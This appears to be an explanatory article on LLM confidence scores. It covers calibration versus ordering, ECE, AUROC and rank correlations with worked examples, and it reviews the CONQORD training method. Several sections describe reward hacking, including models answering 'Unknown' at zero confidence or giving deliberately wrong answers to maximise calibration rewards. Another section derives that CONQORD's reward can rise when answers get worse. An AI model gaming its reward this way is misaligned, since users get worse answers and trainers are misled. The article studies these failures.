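# Confidence ordered by answer quality: what the ordering requires and how it is measured

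## Ordering and calibration: two standards for confidence

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an answer and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Large language models can supply one with every answer, and people and software act on it. For example, a program may release an answer when confidence is high, and search for more evidence or pass the question to a person when confidence is low.

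Calibration requires a model's confidence numbers to match how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Ordering requires only that better answers get higher numbers. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them "calibration" and "ranking performance".

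### Confidence scores and quality scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score without anyone having to ask the model for one. Some tasks, such as fact-checking, allow a simpler version. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) separately adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" and of those that mean "false". The score is the difference between the two sums, unless the two most likely tokens already agree on the verdict.

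Verbalised confidence is a score that the model writes in its reply, such as "90%". To measure agreement among samples, a researcher asks the model the same question several times and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven of eight replies agree, the score is 0.875. Neither method needs access to the model's token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the same model's token probabilities may be well calibrated where its verbalised confidence is not, or the reverse.

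Evaluating a confidence score also requires a quality score, which is the grade each answer receives. The grade is often binary, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but it can also be a value on a graded scale. *When to Trust LLMs* (Tao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) grades responses with a reward model, a second network trained to give better responses higher scores. Grades can be wrong. The language model used as the grader in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) agreed with human annotators on 91.0% of the answers checked.

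Eight answers are enough to show how the two standards work. Four are right and four are wrong:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Quality | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stress that calibration is a property of groups of answers. It describes how often answers at 0.90 are right, not whether any particular one is.

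The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the mean confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

Grouping the eight answers by their exact confidence value gives five groups. At 0.95, one of the two answers is right, so the gap is 0.45. At 0.90, both are right, so the gap is 0.10. At 0.80, one of the two is right, so the gap is 0.30. The single answers at 0.60 and 0.50 are both wrong, so their gaps are 0.60 and 0.50. The weighted average is (2 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 8 = 0.35. This error is large and mostly due to overconfidence, since the mean confidence is 0.80 and the accuracy is 0.50.

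The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If the analyst cuts the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals, the answers at 0.95 and 0.90 fall into the same group and their opposite errors partly cancel. The ECE drops to 0.30, although no confidence has changed. Brom and Weigang, who use fifteen equal intervals, add that the estimate is too high when groups hold few answers. Both effects are large with eight answers and shrink with thousands, but they never vanish, so published ECE values are comparable only if the grouping was the same.

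### Pairwise ordering and ordering on average

Pairwise ordering is perfect when the better answer in every pair has the higher confidence. If answers are simply right or wrong, only pairs with one right and one wrong answer count. The four right and four wrong answers here make 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. Answer A has higher confidence than three of the wrong answers and is tied with B. Answers C and D each rank above three wrong answers and below B. Answer E ranks above G and H, is tied with F, and ranks below B. In total, 11 pairs are in order, 2 are tied, and 3 are reversed, and the reversed pairs all involve B, the wrong answer with confidence 0.95.

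Tao and colleagues state the requirement more strictly. For any two responses, the confidence of one must be at most that of the other *if and only if* its quality is at most that of the other. Two responses of equal quality must therefore have equal confidence. This makes little difference when a reward model grades on a fine scale, because exact ties in quality are rare. With right-or-wrong grades, however, all right answers would need the same confidence, and all wrong answers would need a different one. Most users of a confidence score would not want that, because a sensible score should distinguish a sum the model has checked twice from a date it is unsure of, even if both turn out right.

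Ordering on average is a weaker standard, since it requires mean quality to rise with confidence but allows individual pairs to be out of order. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) introduced this standard for language models as rank-calibration, along with a measure of it, the rank-calibration error (RCE). The eight answers also fail it, because mean quality drops at the highest confidence. Mean quality is 0 at confidences of 0.50 and 0.60, 0.5 at 0.80, 1 at 0.90, and 0.5 at 0.95.

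A perfectly calibrated model can order its answers correctly on average without ordering every pair correctly. Ordering on average requires only that answers with higher confidence be more likely to be right, while perfect pairwise ordering requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.90, of which nine are right, and ten at 0.60, of which six are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its mean quality rises with confidence. Yet each of the six right answers at 0.60 scores below the one wrong answer at 0.90. Of the 75 right-wrong pairs, 36 are in order, 6 are reversed and 33 are tied. Changing the score given to each group would not produce perfect pairwise ordering, because the wrong answer in the first group would still have the same score as the nine right ones.

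If every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, the answers are also ordered on average, because mean quality is 0 up to some confidence and 1 above it, so it never falls as confidence rises. Perfect calibration also guarantees ordering on average, since accuracy at each confidence equals that confidence, but it does not guarantee that any given share of pairs is in order.

### Five measures from one set of pairs

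Perfect pairwise ordering is unattainable, so researchers measure how close a score comes to it. The five common measures all start from the same comparisons and differ mainly in how they handle ties.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Treatment of ties in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | (11 + ½ × 2) / 16 | 0.75 | Each tied right-wrong pair earns half a point |
| Somers' D | (11 − 3) / 16 | 0.50 | Tied right-wrong pairs count in the total and earn nothing |
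| Goodman-Kruskal gamma | (11 − 3) / (11 + 3) | 0.57 | Tied pairs drop out |
| Kendall's tau-b | (11 − 3) / √(16 × 25) | 0.40 | Every tie in confidence, whatever the quality, shrinks the denominator |
| Spearman | 16 / √(40.5 × 32) | 0.44 | Tied answers share their average rank |

AUROC is the most widely used measure of ordering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 on average if confidence is random. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold is lowered. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 accepts a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong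 ones. A threshold of 0.90 accepts three quarters of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, and 0.80 accepts all of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The area under the line through these points is 0.75, which matches the pair count. The half credit for ties corresponds to the sloping parts of the line, where lowering the threshold one step admits both right and wrong answers.

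The formula in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) omits that half credit and counts only strict wins, which gives 11/16, or 0.69, for the eight answers. The two versions agree when scores are finely spread. The strict version gives a lower value for verbalised confidence, where ties are common, and a score that never varied would get 0 instead of 0.5.

Somers' D subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of correctly ordered ones and divides by the number of right-wrong pairs. It equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which rescales AUROC to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for a score that carries no information. Somers' D is not symmetric. The denominator of 16 comes from treating quality as the independent variable and confidence as the dependent variable. Swapping them changes the denominator to the number of pairs that differ in confidence. Eight answers make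 28 pairs, and 3 of these are tied in confidence (A with B, C with D, E with F), which leaves 25 and gives a value of 8/25 = 0.32.

Goodman-Kruskal gamma ignores ties and uses only the pairs that the score ranks, which can make a coarse score look better than it is. If the model replaced its numbers with two words, "high" for 0.80 and above and "low" for the rest, three of the ordered pairs and all three reversed pairs would become ties, leaving 8 pairs in order and 8 tied. Gamma would rise from 0.57 to 1, the value for a perfect ordering, even though half of the wrong answers would be labeled "high". AUROC would stay at 0.75, because the effects of turning three ordered pairs and three reversed pairs into ties cancel.

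Kendall's tau-b has the same numerator, divided by √(16 × 25), where 16 is the number of pairs that differ in quality and 25 is the number that differ in confidence. It is therefore the geometric mean of the two versions of Somers' D, √(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.40.

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied answers share the average of the places they occupy, known as the mid-rank. From the lowest confidence upwards the ranks are 1 and 2 for H and G, 3.5 for E and F, 5.5 for C and D, and 7.5 for A and B. In quality the four wrong answers share rank 2.5 and the four right ones share 6.5. Multiplying the deviations from the mean rank of 4.5 and adding them up gives 16. The squared deviations add up to 40.5 for confidence and 32 for quality, and 16 / √(40.5 × 32) = 0.44. (In Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic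 Inference for Rank Correlations*, this tie-corrected version goes by the name of grade correlation.)

### Why tau-b and Spearman stop short of 1

Even the best ordering that these eight confidence values allow would give a tau-b below 1. If the four right answers had confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 and the four wrong ones were lower, all 16 pairs would be in order. AUROC, Somers' D and gamma would each equal 1, but tau-b would be 16/20 = 0.80 and Spearman 32/36 = 0.89. A tau-b of 0.40 beside an AUROC of 0.75 is therefore not evidence of a flaw that AUROC fails to measure.

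The shortfall comes from pairs of answers with equal quality but different confidence. Two right answers at 0.95 and 0.90, for example, are tied in quality but not in confidence, which keeps both coefficients below 1. Either coefficient can reach 1 only if every tie in quality is also a tie in confidence. This is the two-way condition of Tao and colleagues, and with right-or-wrong grades it allows only two confidence values. Pohle and colleagues study the general question of whether a coefficient can reach 1 under perfect dependence, which they call attainability. They write that for discrete data, tau-b and the tie-corrected Spearman only lessen the problem, while gamma removes it.

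The ceiling also depends on accuracy. For Kendall's tau without a correction for ties, *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) derives a ceiling of about 2π(1 − π) when one variable has two values and the other is continuous, where π is the share of either value. Tau-b divides tau by the square root of the share of pairs that differ in quality, which is also about 2π(1 − π), so its ceiling is √(2π(1 − π)). The same steps give √(3π(1 − π)) for Spearman. If a model never repeats a confidence value, the ceilings for tau-b and Spearman are 0.71 and 0.87 when it is right half the time, and 0.42 and 0.52 when it is right nine times in ten.

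This makes raw values misleading when comparing models. With no ties in confidence, a tau-b of 0.40 corresponds to a middling AUROC of 0.78 at 50% accuracy but a nearly perfect 0.97 at 90% accuracy. AUROC is the safer choice when answers are graded right or wrong.

AUROC is less suitable when answer quality is graded, because it needs a cut-off that turns grades into right and wrong, which discards information. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) compared Pearson's correlation, Spearman, gamma, tau-b, tau-c (a variant of tau that adjusts for unequal numbers of categories) and Somers' D on artificial data. They drew pairs of variables with a known correlation, sorted one variable into ordered categories of about equal size, and transformed the other with functions such as the exponential. Spearman recovered the known correlation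 most accurately and with the least variance. This supports using Spearman when quality has several levels with similar numbers of answers, but the result does not carry over to two levels of very unequal size, which a highly accurate model produces.

### What a change of scale does

Halving every confidence in the example gives 0.475, 0.475, 0.45, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. Every pair keeps its order and ties remain ties, so AUROC, Somers' D, gamma, tau-b and Spearman are unchanged. The ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.24, the weighted average of the new gaps of 0.025, 0.55, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25. The confidences are now closer to the observed accuracy overall, but the two answers at 0.45 are both right, so their confidence is far too low.

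Halving is one example of a strictly increasing rescaling, which changes the numbers but keeps their order. Such a rescaling cannot affect a measure that depends only on order. One such measure is the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy as a system declines more and more of its least confident answers.

Real systems differ by rescalings of this kind. Brom and Weigang compare two models that choose among options supplied by the caller. Laya, an openly available model, outputs the probability of the top option, here called m. Jev, a commercial model, outputs (k × m − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of options. A top probability of 0.90 becomes 0.875 with five options and 0.80 with two. If k is fixed, every threshold on one scale has a corresponding threshold on the other that accepts exactly the same answers. If k varies between questions, the formula varies too,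 and a corresponding threshold is no longer guaranteed.

Laya also reports a confidence based on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options. With three or more options, this score can rank answers differently from the top probability. For example, the probabilities 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have a higher top probability than 0.50, 0.50 and 0, but a lower entropy-based score, about 0.09 compared with 0.37. Whether two confidence scores rank answers the same way therefore depends on their formulas, not on how similar their values look.

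The opposite failure is a score that is calibrated but doesn't order the answers. If the model states 0.5 for all eight answers and half of them are right, the ECE is 0. But all 16 pairs are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't be used to tell one answer from another. (Gamma, tau-b and Spearman are undefined here because each would require dividing by zero.) *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error and treats right and wrong answers alike. In practice, the confidence doesn't have to match the accuracy exactly. Wang and colleagues note that where accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence yields a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always states 97% has an ECE of 0.02.

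The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), might seem to settle the matter by covering both standards at once. It splits into parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap averaged over groups. Resolution is the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The original eight confidences have a Brier score of 0.152 − 0.125 + 0.250 = 0.277, where lower is better. The constant 0.5 scores 0 − 0 + 0.250 = 0.250, so an uninformative constant does better than confidences that put most pairs in order. Halving the eight values improves their scale without changing the information in them, so resolution stays at 0.125 while reliability falls to 0.097. The total becomes 0.222, which is better than the constant's.

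Measurements on actual models show the same gap between calibration and ordering. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbalised confidence, agreement among samples and a signal read from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, with no statistically significant difference between the best and worst. Agreement nevertheless had more than double the resolution of verbalised confidence, a difference that ECE alone would not have shown. Each signal's pooled ECE came from a somewhat different set of questions, which weakens the direct comparison. Resolution is also an imperfect measure of ordering, since it would stay the same if the model swapped its high and low numbers.

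Methods that adjust confidence after the fact can likewise change AUROC and ECE by very different amounts. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refines a raw confidence score with evidence on whether the steps of a model's reasoning support its conclusion. It reports an average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC and a relative reduction in ECE of up to 45.0%. Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the contrast, but a large fall in ECE need not bring a comparable gain in ordering.

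### Why researchers often ignore the scale

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC over ECE and the Brier score because calibration measures require confidence scores that can be read as probabilities. Verbalised confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among samples moves in coarse steps whose size depends on how many samples the researcher draws. Both may still be higher when answers are correct, and AUROC can detect this because it ignores scale.

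The scale errors are well documented. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) recounts earlier work in which verbalised confidence was often too high, usually fell between 80% and 100%, and was usually a multiple of 5. Models can also state less confidence than their accuracy warrants, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Such a model has an ECE well above zero but may still rank its answers well.

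Agreement is a coarse score when there are few samples. With two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1, and with eight it moves in steps of one eighth. Its lower end also depends on the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) observes that agreement cannot fall much below one quarter on four-option questions, where even random picks often coincide, but can fall far lower on competition mathematics with open-ended answers. An agreement of 0.3 is therefore close to guessing on the four-option questions but may be informative on the mathematics. For this reason, the study treats agreement as a score rather than a calibrated probability. It still found the score informative, since all twelve rank correlations it reports between agreement and correctness were positive, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

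Del and colleagues measured how informative such signals are in three mid-sized open models that reason at length before they answer, using 17 tasks. Verbalised confidence from a single reply reached an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Agreement between two replies reached 0.71, 0.67 and 0.63 in the same fields, and agreement among eight reached 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71. These values are all well above 0.5, which an uninformative score would give, but far from the 1 of a perfect ordering.

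A measure of order works even when confidence scores can't be read as probabilities. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) computed AUROC for 20 models from confidence ratings on a scale of 0 to 3, with 524 questions per model. ECE would be meaningless for these ratings without a rule for converting them to percentages. The 14 models that passed the study's validity screen had an average AUROC of 0.62, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 93% of the questions correctly, reached 0.72.

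Scale matters again when two scores are combined. Del and colleagues also tested the plain average of verbalised confidence and agreement. With two replies for each measure, the average reached an AUROC of 0.84 in mathematics, compared with 0.73 for verbalised confidence alone and 0.71 for agreement alone. Halving the verbalised numbers before averaging would not change their own AUROC, but it would double the relative weight of agreement, so the combined score could rank the answers differently.

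## CONQORD: training a model to state higher confidence for better answers

Pairwise ordering can be a training target as well as a test. In 2024, Tao and colleagues used it to train a language model to state higher confidence for better answers. Their method is called CONQORD, short for "CONfidence-Quality-ORDer-preserving alignment approach". The ordering applies to any two answers, including answers to different questions.

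Tao and colleagues chose to train the model to order its confidence by answer quality because nobody knows the correct confidence for a free-form answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example outputs, would require that number for every training answer, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score what the model writes.

### Reinforcement learning and reward models

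In reinforcement learning, the model writes an output, a program scores that output with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. CONQORD uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the model in small steps.

A program can compute the reward directly if it can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. For open-ended text, developers usually train a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. The developer converts a language model into one that outputs a single number, then shows it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen by a judge and one rejected. The loss, which training reduces, is

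loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to the scores of all answers to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

### The first attempt and its shortcut

Tao and colleagues first tried a single reward model that scored an answer and its confidence together. They started from Helpful & Harmless, a dataset of answer pairs, and treated the preferred answer in each pair as good and the other as bad. Each answer appeared twice in their training data, once with confidence 0.9 and once with 0.1. They labeled good answers at 0.9 and bad answers at 0.1 "chosen", and good answers at 0.1 and bad answers at 0.9 "rejected".

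Training Llama-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this reward lowered its ECE but also its accuracy. Tao and colleagues suspected that the model was earning the reward without answering well, since confidence matches quality as closely in a poor answer with low confidence as in a good answer with high confidence. The training pairs did not rule this out, because they never compared a good answer at 0.9 confidence with a bad answer at 0.1.

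The fall in accuracy is weak evidence for the shortcut. For one of the two test sets, the accuracy axis in Tao and colleagues' chart runs only from 0.220 to 0.240, so accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. With 817 questions, the standard error of an accuracy in that range is 1.5 points.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) later demonstrated the shortcut in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with rewards that depended on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was right. When the reward was the Brier score alone, with its sign reversed so that higher was better, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. On easy mathematics problems it was 0.03%, compared with 95% for a model trained only to answer correctly. The model could get the highest possible reward by replying "Unknown"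 with confidence 0, because a wrong answer with confidence 0 is perfectly calibrated.

Adding a reward for right answers prevents this only if that reward is large enough. One scheme that Tan and colleagues tested gives 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer with confidence c and −kc² for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p and states c = p has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this equals p², which is never negative. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets 0, so the model does better by giving such answers to questions it would probably get wrong.

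The experiments matched this calculation. Tan and colleagues removed some of the source documents from a set of questions. On these questions, the scheme with k = 2 cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on the hard ones and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. With k = 1, accuracy was 20% on the hard ones and 63% on the easy ones.

### A reward in two parts

CONQORD scores the answer and the match between answer and confidence separately. A reward model trained on the original answer pairs, without any confidences attached, gives each answer i a quality score q_i. The alignment reward then compares the answer with every other answer j:

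A_i = Σ (c_i − c_j)(q_i − q_j), summed over all j other than i

A pair of answers adds to the reward if the better answer has the higher confidence and subtracts from it if the order is reversed. A tie in either confidence or quality adds nothing. The total reward is q_i + α × A_i, where α sets the weight of the alignment term A_i. Tao and colleagues used α = 0.4 in their main experiments.

### What the alignment reward favours

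The results in this part follow from the formula and are not claims made by Tao and colleagues. Adding up the alignment rewards of all n answers in a batch gives

Σ A_i = 2n Σ c_i q_i − 2 (Σ c_i)(Σ q_i) = 2n² × Cov(c, q)

CONQORD rewards the covariance of confidence and quality, Cov(c, q), which is the average product of their deviations from their means. Covariance depends on how far apart the numbers are, whereas the criterion concerns only their order.

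The two can conflict. Take three answers with quality scores of 1, 2 and 6:

| Confidences for qualities 1, 2 and 6 | Order of the three pairs | Total alignment reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | All in order | 10.8 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.9 | Two in order, one reversed | 13.8 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Two in order, one tied | 18 |

The perfectly ordered confidences get the lowest reward. The confidences in the last row get the highest total possible for values between 0 and 1, although they break the criterion by giving the same confidence to answers of different quality.

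This happens because A_i is linear in c_i. With the other answers fixed, raising c_i by one unit changes A_i by n(q_i − q̄), where q̄ is the average quality in the batch. The reward is therefore highest at confidence 1 for an answer that is better than average and at confidence 0 for one that is worse. In the example the average is 3, so the answer with quality 2 earns the most reward at confidence 0, even when the worse answer has a confidence of 0.2.

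With right-or-wrong grades, a confidence of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would satisfy the criterion exactly. But the model has no access to the grades when it states its confidence, so the confidence can depend only on the answer's expected quality. If half of the answers in a batch are right, an answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance are both better than average in expectation, so the reward pushes the confidence for both towards 1 and the difference between them is lost.

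A proper scoring rule avoids this push because its expected value is best when confidence matches the true probability of being right (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025). Under the Brier score, for example, an answer with a 55% chance of being right has the best expected score at a confidence of 0.55. The linear form also has a known weakness in ordering. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* that a linear pairwise objective can keep improving without any gain in AUROC. However, their proof multiplies the scores without limit, which is impossible for confidences between 0 and 1.

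The formula also treats quality and confidence symmetrically, so raising q_i by one point changes A_i by n(c_i − c̄), where c̄ is the average confidence. This change is negative when an answer's confidence is below average, so making that answer worse raises its alignment reward. If the sum covers a batch of 32 answers, the size Tao and colleagues used, with no further rescaling, and the average confidence is 0.5, then making an answer with confidence 0 one point worse lowers its quality reward by 1 and raises its alignment reward by 0.4 × 32 × 0.5 = 6.4. Separating the two rewards therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut, and the outcome depends on the weights, as in the scheme of Tan and colleagues.

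### Outliers and comparisons between questions

Tao and colleagues write that the reward is robust to outliers because it preserves order. It is robust to outliers in confidence, which must lie between 0 and 1, but not to outliers in quality, because a reward model's scores have no fixed limits.

Four answers with qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 average 2.5, so the reward pushes the third answer's confidence up. If the best answer scored 40 instead of 4, the average would be 11.5, and the reward would push the third answer's confidence down, 17 times as strongly, even though that answer would still be better than two of the others and worse than one. A reward that counted ordered pairs minus reversed pairs would not change.

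Tao and colleagues' criterion also needs a quality scale that all questions share, which the pairwise training doesn't guarantee. The quality reward model's loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 on one question need not mean the same as a score of 3 on another. If the reward model gives low scores to all answers on one topic, the alignment reward will push confidence on that topic towards 0, even where the answers are right.

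### What may hold confidence back from 0 and 1

The reward is highest at the extremes, but training may stop well short of them. CONQORD includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Tao and colleagues gave this penalty a small weight of 0.005.

A rough calculation suggests that this penalty restrains the model only weakly. Suppose the original model would write a confidence of 1.0 only once in a thousand cases and the trained model always does. The penalty is then 0.005 × ln 1000, or about 0.03. For an answer one quality point above average, raising the stated confidence from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.4 × 32 × 0.1 = 1.28 to the reward, again assuming a batch of 32 with no rescaling.

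Small steps are a more likely restraint. Tao and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and made a single update per mini-batch. PPO also clips its objective, which keeps the new model's probabilities close to the old ones in each update, as Wang, Lou and colleagues explain. Training can reinforce only the confidence values the model already writes, so a model that almost never writes 0.0 has few chances to learn that 0.0 would be rewarded. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* treats this dependence on sampled values as a limitation of such training in general, and proposes first changing how the model tends to state confidence.

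### Results on the small models of 2024

Tao and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Today's leading systems are far stronger, so the results are of historical interest. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and on a random sample of 500 items from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it 1 or 0.

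The paper compares CONQORD with the untrained model and two prompting methods. "Top-k" asks for the two best answers and a confidence for each. "CoT+Agg" asks the model to reason step by step and combines stated confidence with agreement among replies. In the table, arrows lead from the untrained model's results to those after CONQORD, and the fifth column gives the better result of the two prompting methods.

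| Model | Test set | ECE | Spearman | Spearman, best prompting method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.02 → 0.11 | −0.03 | 24% → 24% |
| Zephyr 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.21 → 0.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.42 | 42% → 37% |
| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.34 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.14 | 32% → 33% |
| Llama-2 13B | TruthfulQA | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.06 → 0.18 | 0.07 | 30% → 30% |
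| Llama-2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.30 | 43% → 44% |
| Zephyr 7B | Natural Questions | 0.36 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.30 | 0.28 | 46% → 45% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 0.23 → 0.03 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.15 | 35% → 35% |
| Llama-2 13B | Natural Questions | 0.39 → 0.29 | 0.04 → 0.12 | 0.09 | 50% → 50% |

ECE fell and the Spearman correlation rose in all eight rows, but the correlation rose by only 0.02 to 0.15. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.035 with 817 questions and 0.045 with 500, so several of these gains could be due to chance.

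Calibration can improve greatly while ordering improves little, as with Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA. Its ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.023, but its Spearman correlation rose only from 0.03 to 0.15. At 33% accuracy, a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of at most about 0.59.

Both figures make sense if the trained model gave nearly the same confidence to every answer. For a perfectly calibrated score, the Pearson correlation between confidence and right-or-wrong grades equals the standard deviation of the confidences divided by that of the grades. After training, Mistral's correlation was 0.155 and its grades had a standard deviation of 0.47, which implies that its confidences had a standard deviation of only about 0.07. This is an estimate because the ECE was not exactly zero. It suggests that Mistral mostly learned to state a confidence near its overall accuracy of one third, and that its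 confidences had not moved to 0 and 1.

The alignment reward can't explain why Mistral settled at the right level, because adding 0.1 to every confidence leaves the differences, and so the reward, unchanged. Part of the reason may be that untrained models usually start out overconfident. From 0.9, confidence can rise by only 0.1 but fall by 0.9, so pushing better and worse answers apart tends to lower the average. Nothing ensures that the average stops at the right level. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2 13B trained with CONQORD had an ECE of 0.49, worse than the 0.37 of CoT+Agg, although CONQORD's ordering was the best of the four methods.

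Prompting gave a higher Spearman correlation than CONQORD in two of the eight rows. The difference was negligible for Zephyr on TruthfulQA, but for Llama-2 7B on Natural Questions, the prompting method CoT+Agg reached 0.30 and CONQORD 0.18. CoT+Agg also answered more of those questions correctly, 49% against 44%. Tao and colleagues defend CONQORD in this case by pointing to its lower ECE, 0.23 against 0.33. That is a fair argument that CONQORD was better calibrated, but they had set out to make confidence rise with answer quality.

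The gains may be modest partly because training and testing used different measures of quality. The reward model was trained on preferences about helpful and harmless answers, while GPT-4 graded the test answers for factual correctness. A polite, detailed but false answer could therefore get a high score during training. The model would then learn to state high confidence in such answers, which would count as an ordering error in testing.

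Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the eight rows, which suggests that the models didn't learn the shortcut in those cases. The exception is Zephyr on TruthfulQA, which lost about five percentage points, or 42 right answers. That is more than twice the largest loss that the first attempt could have caused on Llama-2 7B, so the claim that CONQORD preserves accuracy doesn't hold for every model. When Tao and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1, accuracy changed little, and ECE fell as α rose.

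### Using confidence to trigger retrieval

Tao and colleagues also tested using the trained confidence to decide when to retrieve documents. If the model's confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents on the question and had the model answer again with them. Otherwise it kept the first answer.

High-confidence answers were more often right, and retrieval made the low-confidence answers much more accurate. But on TruthfulQA, retrieval could make high-confidence answers worse, which Tao and colleagues attribute to misleading material in the retrieved documents. Retrieving for every question would therefore have made some right answers wrong and used more computation.

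Ordering answers by confidence is enough to decide which to check first, but not where to stop. The thresholds were 0.8 for TruthfulQA and 0.7 for Natural Questions, and a developer would need graded answers to choose a threshold for a new set of questions.

Two examples show what the training was meant to achieve. When asked how long to wait before reporting a missing person, the model gave the same wrong answer, 24 hours, before and after training. Its confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.0, so a retrieval system would have caught the error only after training. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, the model said Georgia with confidence 0.9 before training and correctly said California with confidence 0.8 afterward.

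### Later rewards for ordering

Later methods still compare answers but limit how strongly confidence is pushed towards 0 and 1. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares only answers to the same question, so it needs no shared quality scale. Its loss for each pair is max(0, m − (c_better − c_worse)), where m is a fixed margin. Once the better answer's confidence leads by m, widening the gap doesn't reduce the loss further. With a margin of 0.2, the confidences 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from the earlier example would have no loss, while 0, 0 and 1, which CONQORD scores higher, would have a loss of 0.2 for the tied pair.

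The reward in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) depends only on the rank of a confidence, so raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 without passing another answer's confidence leaves the reward unchanged. In *ORCE*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) fix the answer before training the order of the confidences, so the confidence reward doesn't directly change the answer.

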